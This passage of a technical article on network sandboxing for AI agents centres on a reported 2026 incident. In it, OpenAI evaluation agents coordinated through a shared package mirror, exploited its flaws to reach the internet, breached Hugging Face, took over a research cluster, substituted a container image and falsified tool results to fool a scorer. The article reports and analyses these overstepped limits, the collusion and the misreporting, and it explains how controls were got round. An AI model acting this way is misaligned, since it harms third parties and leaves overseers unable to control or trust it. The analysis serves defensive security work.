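| Also removes sensitive fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Also masks fields and limits changes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also masks secrets within text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

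The finest rules more than doubled the share of runs without a security failure, but the completion rate fell by about nine percentage points. Most of the tasks involved protected data, so a company whose agents rarely handle such data would gain less.

Running time is a minor concern. Each AgentCap check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, and Tran-Truong and colleagues measured one to two microseconds per DelegateGuard decision. Millstone and colleagues didn't measure their proxy's delay, but it makes no additional model calls.

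Finer rules are therefore most useful where strangers can receive data. For the bug-fixing agent, the GET limit on the registry and the path rule for GitHub take one line each and exclude most strangers' accounts. The model API needs the account rule. Parsing Git's upload format or building a separate operation makes more sense if the agent handles private code or has a powerful token.

An experiment by Tran-Truong and colleagues illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's point that overly strict rules are easy to notice. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into DelegateGuard's grants and repeated 45 attacks and 45 legitimate actions. When they left out a needed permission, all 45 legitimate actions failed. When they added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded and all the legitimate actions still worked. A team can therefore start with narrow rules and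 widen them after each refusal, but it has to review every addition.

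## What happens when an approved service is itself compromised?

Rules about what an agent may ask of an allowed service assume that the service works as its makers intended. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found previously unknown flaws in the one service their sandbox let them contact, and used its internet connection to break into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic's incidents had required no such flaw because the machines were already online. OpenAI's network block worked, but the agents got around it through the approved service.

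### The boundary OpenAI declared

OpenAI's first public statement (2026) described an isolated environment in which models could use the network only to install software packages through an internal proxy. According to OpenAI's later technical report, each agent worked in its own container. Some research workloads could read web pages through a controlled cache, but these evaluations had no direct internet access. Agents got packages from an internal mirror, a service that downloads packages from public registries and provides copies. OpenAI ran the mirror on its own machines using JFrog's Artifactory software. Until early July, many workloads shared one credential for the mirror.

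In the notation of the ten-line policy, with invented names, this boundary has a single entry:

```yaml
default: deny
allow:
  - host: packages.example.com    # internal mirror
    port: 443
    credential: shared-reader
```

The bug-fixing agent's policy is longer, and a reviewer would have had little reason to object to this one.

In the ExploitGym evaluation, a model must attack a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block hacking, as Anthropic did in its own tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

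### How agents used the mirror to communicate

The agents first misused the mirror without exploiting any flaw. On 12 May, an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, although OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. According to OpenAI, they left the notes using the shared credential they had received for installing packages.

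OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July and rebuilt the mirror, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had found another place in the mirror where they could write. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that permission to install packages was enough to post there. They also understand that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see one another's package downloads before they exchanged any messages. Removing the shared credential therefore blocked one way of writing to the mirror, but the agents still shared it.

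Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents whose work they could only partly check. They count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

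The board weakened limits OpenAI had set for individual runs. A time limit restricts an agent less if it can start from what hundreds of others have learned. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

### How agents reached the internet

The agents got internet access by exploiting flaws in the package mirror, which had its own connection for downloading packages. On 26 May, they first exploited a flaw to use that connection for other purposes. A month later, they exploited another to become administrators of the mirror. In early July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, but the agents found more in the rebuilt version.

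On 9 July, an agent that had gained root access to the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then reached the internet through the mirror. The agent could now reach the whole internet, even though the enforced rule still matched the declared policy.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run as one system). Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600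 actions.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet through the mirror | An OpenAI team saw both |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of the mirror | A monitoring tool reported network scanning, but the evaluation continued |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the mirror and resumed the evaluations |
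| 8–13 July | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 19–21 July | Took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and discover its link to the attack |

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

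The two investigations differ over the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that they were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden texts, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. On Wijk and colleagues' account, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason for going online.

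### What a list of domains leaves out

A policy entry for the mirror contains its name, and perhaps a port and a credential. It doesn't show how many agents the mirror serves or whether the mirror can contact the internet, so a reviewer has to look for both facts in the service's own configuration.

Two agents can communicate through a service if one can change something there that the other can observe. Neither needs permission to contact the other, so neither policy describes the channel. Allowing only GET requests may not close it, because a package mirror that caches its downloads changes its contents in response to a GET request, and other users may be able to see the change. To close the channel, an operator can give each run its own mirror and delete it afterwards, or put the packages in the container before the agent starts.

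Some agents share a service by design. For example, several bug-fixing agents working on the same GitHub project are supposed to see one another's code. But this means one agent's messages can influence another agent, even if they began as a prompt injection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because doing so was outside its task. It went ahead after another agent posted its approval with a six-minute deadline.

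### Transitive reach

Transitive reach is what an agent could reach through an allowed service if it took over that service. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) bases its advice on the same idea: if a workload can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can also reach whatever that destination can reach.

A reviewer can work this out by drawing a graph. Each sandbox, service and website is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first can open a connection to the second. Let C be the set of services that the agent controls. Its reach is then:

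R(C) = {v : some path from the sandbox to v passes only through services in C}

If the agent controls no services, only the arrows that leave the sandbox count, so R(∅) is the effective allowlist E. Taking over one allowed service, s, adds every destination that s can contact:

R({s}) = E ∪ out(s)

As declared, the bug-fixing agent reaches GitHub, the npm registry and Anthropic's API. If the registry fell, the agent would also reach everything the registry's servers can contact, which an outsider can't list. Taking over the public registry would be a serious attack on a company that the developer doesn't control. A more realistic case is a company that replaces the registry with its own mirror, as OpenAI did. Suppose that this mirror keeps its packages on a storage server:

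| Situation | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| The mirror works as intended | GitHub, the mirror and the model API |
| The agent controls a mirror that can contact any website | The same three hosts, the storage server and the whole internet |
| The agent controls a mirror that can contact only the npm registry and the storage server | The same three hosts, the npm registry and the storage server |

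The agent's policy file is identical in all three cases. If the agent also took over the storage server, that server's connections would count too.

A compromised mirror can do damage through the software it delivers as well as through its connections, because other machines run that software. From 9 July, OpenAI's agents worked on replacing a trusted container image in the mirror with one of their own, and they succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran the substitute. If the bug-fixing agent controlled its company's mirror, it could send harmful packages to every developer who installs from that mirror. A complete graph therefore needs a second kind of arrow, from a service to the machines that run its software.

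The graph shows what a takeover would expose, but not how likely a takeover is. If a reviewer assumes that every service can be compromised, the graph will show that almost any agent can reach the whole internet. The graph is most useful when the reviewer assumes that only one or two services are compromised at a time, starting with those the company runs itself, because the company can inspect and restrict their connections.

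GitLab recommends limiting the mirror's outgoing connections to the registries whose packages it serves. This seems the most valuable of its four recommendations, since it still helps after the agent has found a flaw in the mirror. The limit has to be outside the mirror, so that an agent that controls the mirror can't remove it. GitLab also advises blocking functions that an ordinary package download never uses, such as administration, and monitoring the mirror for unusual traffic. Its fourth recommendation is to secure any service that untrusted code can reach as thoroughly as one on the public internet.

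### Why the warnings did not end the evaluations

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. The team that saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May evidently didn't get this information to the people who later needed it. On 27 June, responders traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but signs of hacking may have looked normal in a hacking test.

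The outage of 4 July led to a more serious response. OpenAI took the mirror offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had made the agents administrators and reported it to JFrog. But the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or what it meant. They repaired a break-in at one service, but the larger problem was that agents could reach one another and the internet. The rebuilt mirror still had an internet connection, and agents could still write to it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

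Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have ended the runs in progress but might not have prevented the later attack. A pause is useful only if someone uses it to find out what the agents could reach. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI paused a number of evaluations in early July, then restarted them with much the same structure.

The July repairs were all preventive. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and relied on the agents not to find another. When the agents found one, no independent control ended their runs. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the renewed activity, and by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems.

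OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI refined its monitoring with hindsight from the same incident. A simple traffic check might also have worked. GitLab points out that a package mirror normally handles short connections, small downloads and few failed requests. The main message board contained about 1.2 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, which is clearly different from normal package use.

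Monitors also need records that the agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified some tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they examined. The falsifications were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The two accounts may concern different records, but a transcript can't be fully reliable if an agent can control the program that reports what its commands did. A network log from a firewall outside the sandbox doesn't depend on that program.

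### How well OpenAI's changes answer the failures

Removing the shared credential in early July was sensible, partly because sharing a credential makes it harder to tell which agent did what, but it didn't stop the messages. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the mirror from its research containers, which closed both the message board and the agents' main route to the internet. Agents still need packages for some tasks, so OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain. Each replacement needs its own check for shared storage and outgoing connections.

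JFrog has also fixed its software, and one set of Artifactory release notes lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). These fixes protect other customers, but OpenAI's experience in July suggests that fixing known flaws isn't enough when agents can find new ones within days.

OpenAI now uses technical controls to deny high-risk workloads any route to the internet, including routes through other services. This corrects the central mistake of applying the rule only to the agent's own connections. The ban exempts a cached internet service that some workflows need. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used OpenAI's earlier web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. The exemption is therefore safe only if the new service can't send agents' requests to live websites.

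**Two independent network layers.** OpenAI now restricts high-risk workloads both at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster. The old design had two possible exits side by side, the direct connection and the mirror, and the agents needed only one. Suppose that each exit has a 1% chance of failing during an evaluation. The chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

If the agents instead have to get through two barriers in a row, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is:

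0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

The percentages are invented, and the second calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently. One flaw could defeat both if they use the same software or if one administrator account controls them. On 19 July, agents with control of an OpenAI cluster created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic. This potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI is therefore adding controls that should prevent a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundary.

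High-risk code now has to run in a virtual machine. This addresses part of the July activity, in which agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from one of the mirror's containers to the machine underneath. In a virtual machine, the same flaw would give an agent control of the guest but not of the host. The requirement would not have blocked the route through the mirror. On 9 July, an agent already controlled the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the network control outside that machine held.

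**Continuous automated testing.** OpenAI had tested this sandbox before the incident. A reviewer who tried a direct connection would have seen it fail, as it did for the agent on 9 July. OpenAI is now building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments, including the supporting services. These attacks are closer to what the agents did than a direct connection test is, and they can detect changes that weaken a boundary after its first review. But the July evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, so a smaller test that finds nothing is weak evidence that such a group would find nothing.

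OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody decided to stop it. Responders are now expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This depends on someone answering the alert, and OpenAI is still working on a system that stops evaluations if nobody does.

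Outside evidence on these changes is limited. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and planned repairs from the study. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. That could reduce escape attempts, but the network layers still have to block escapes when the training fails.
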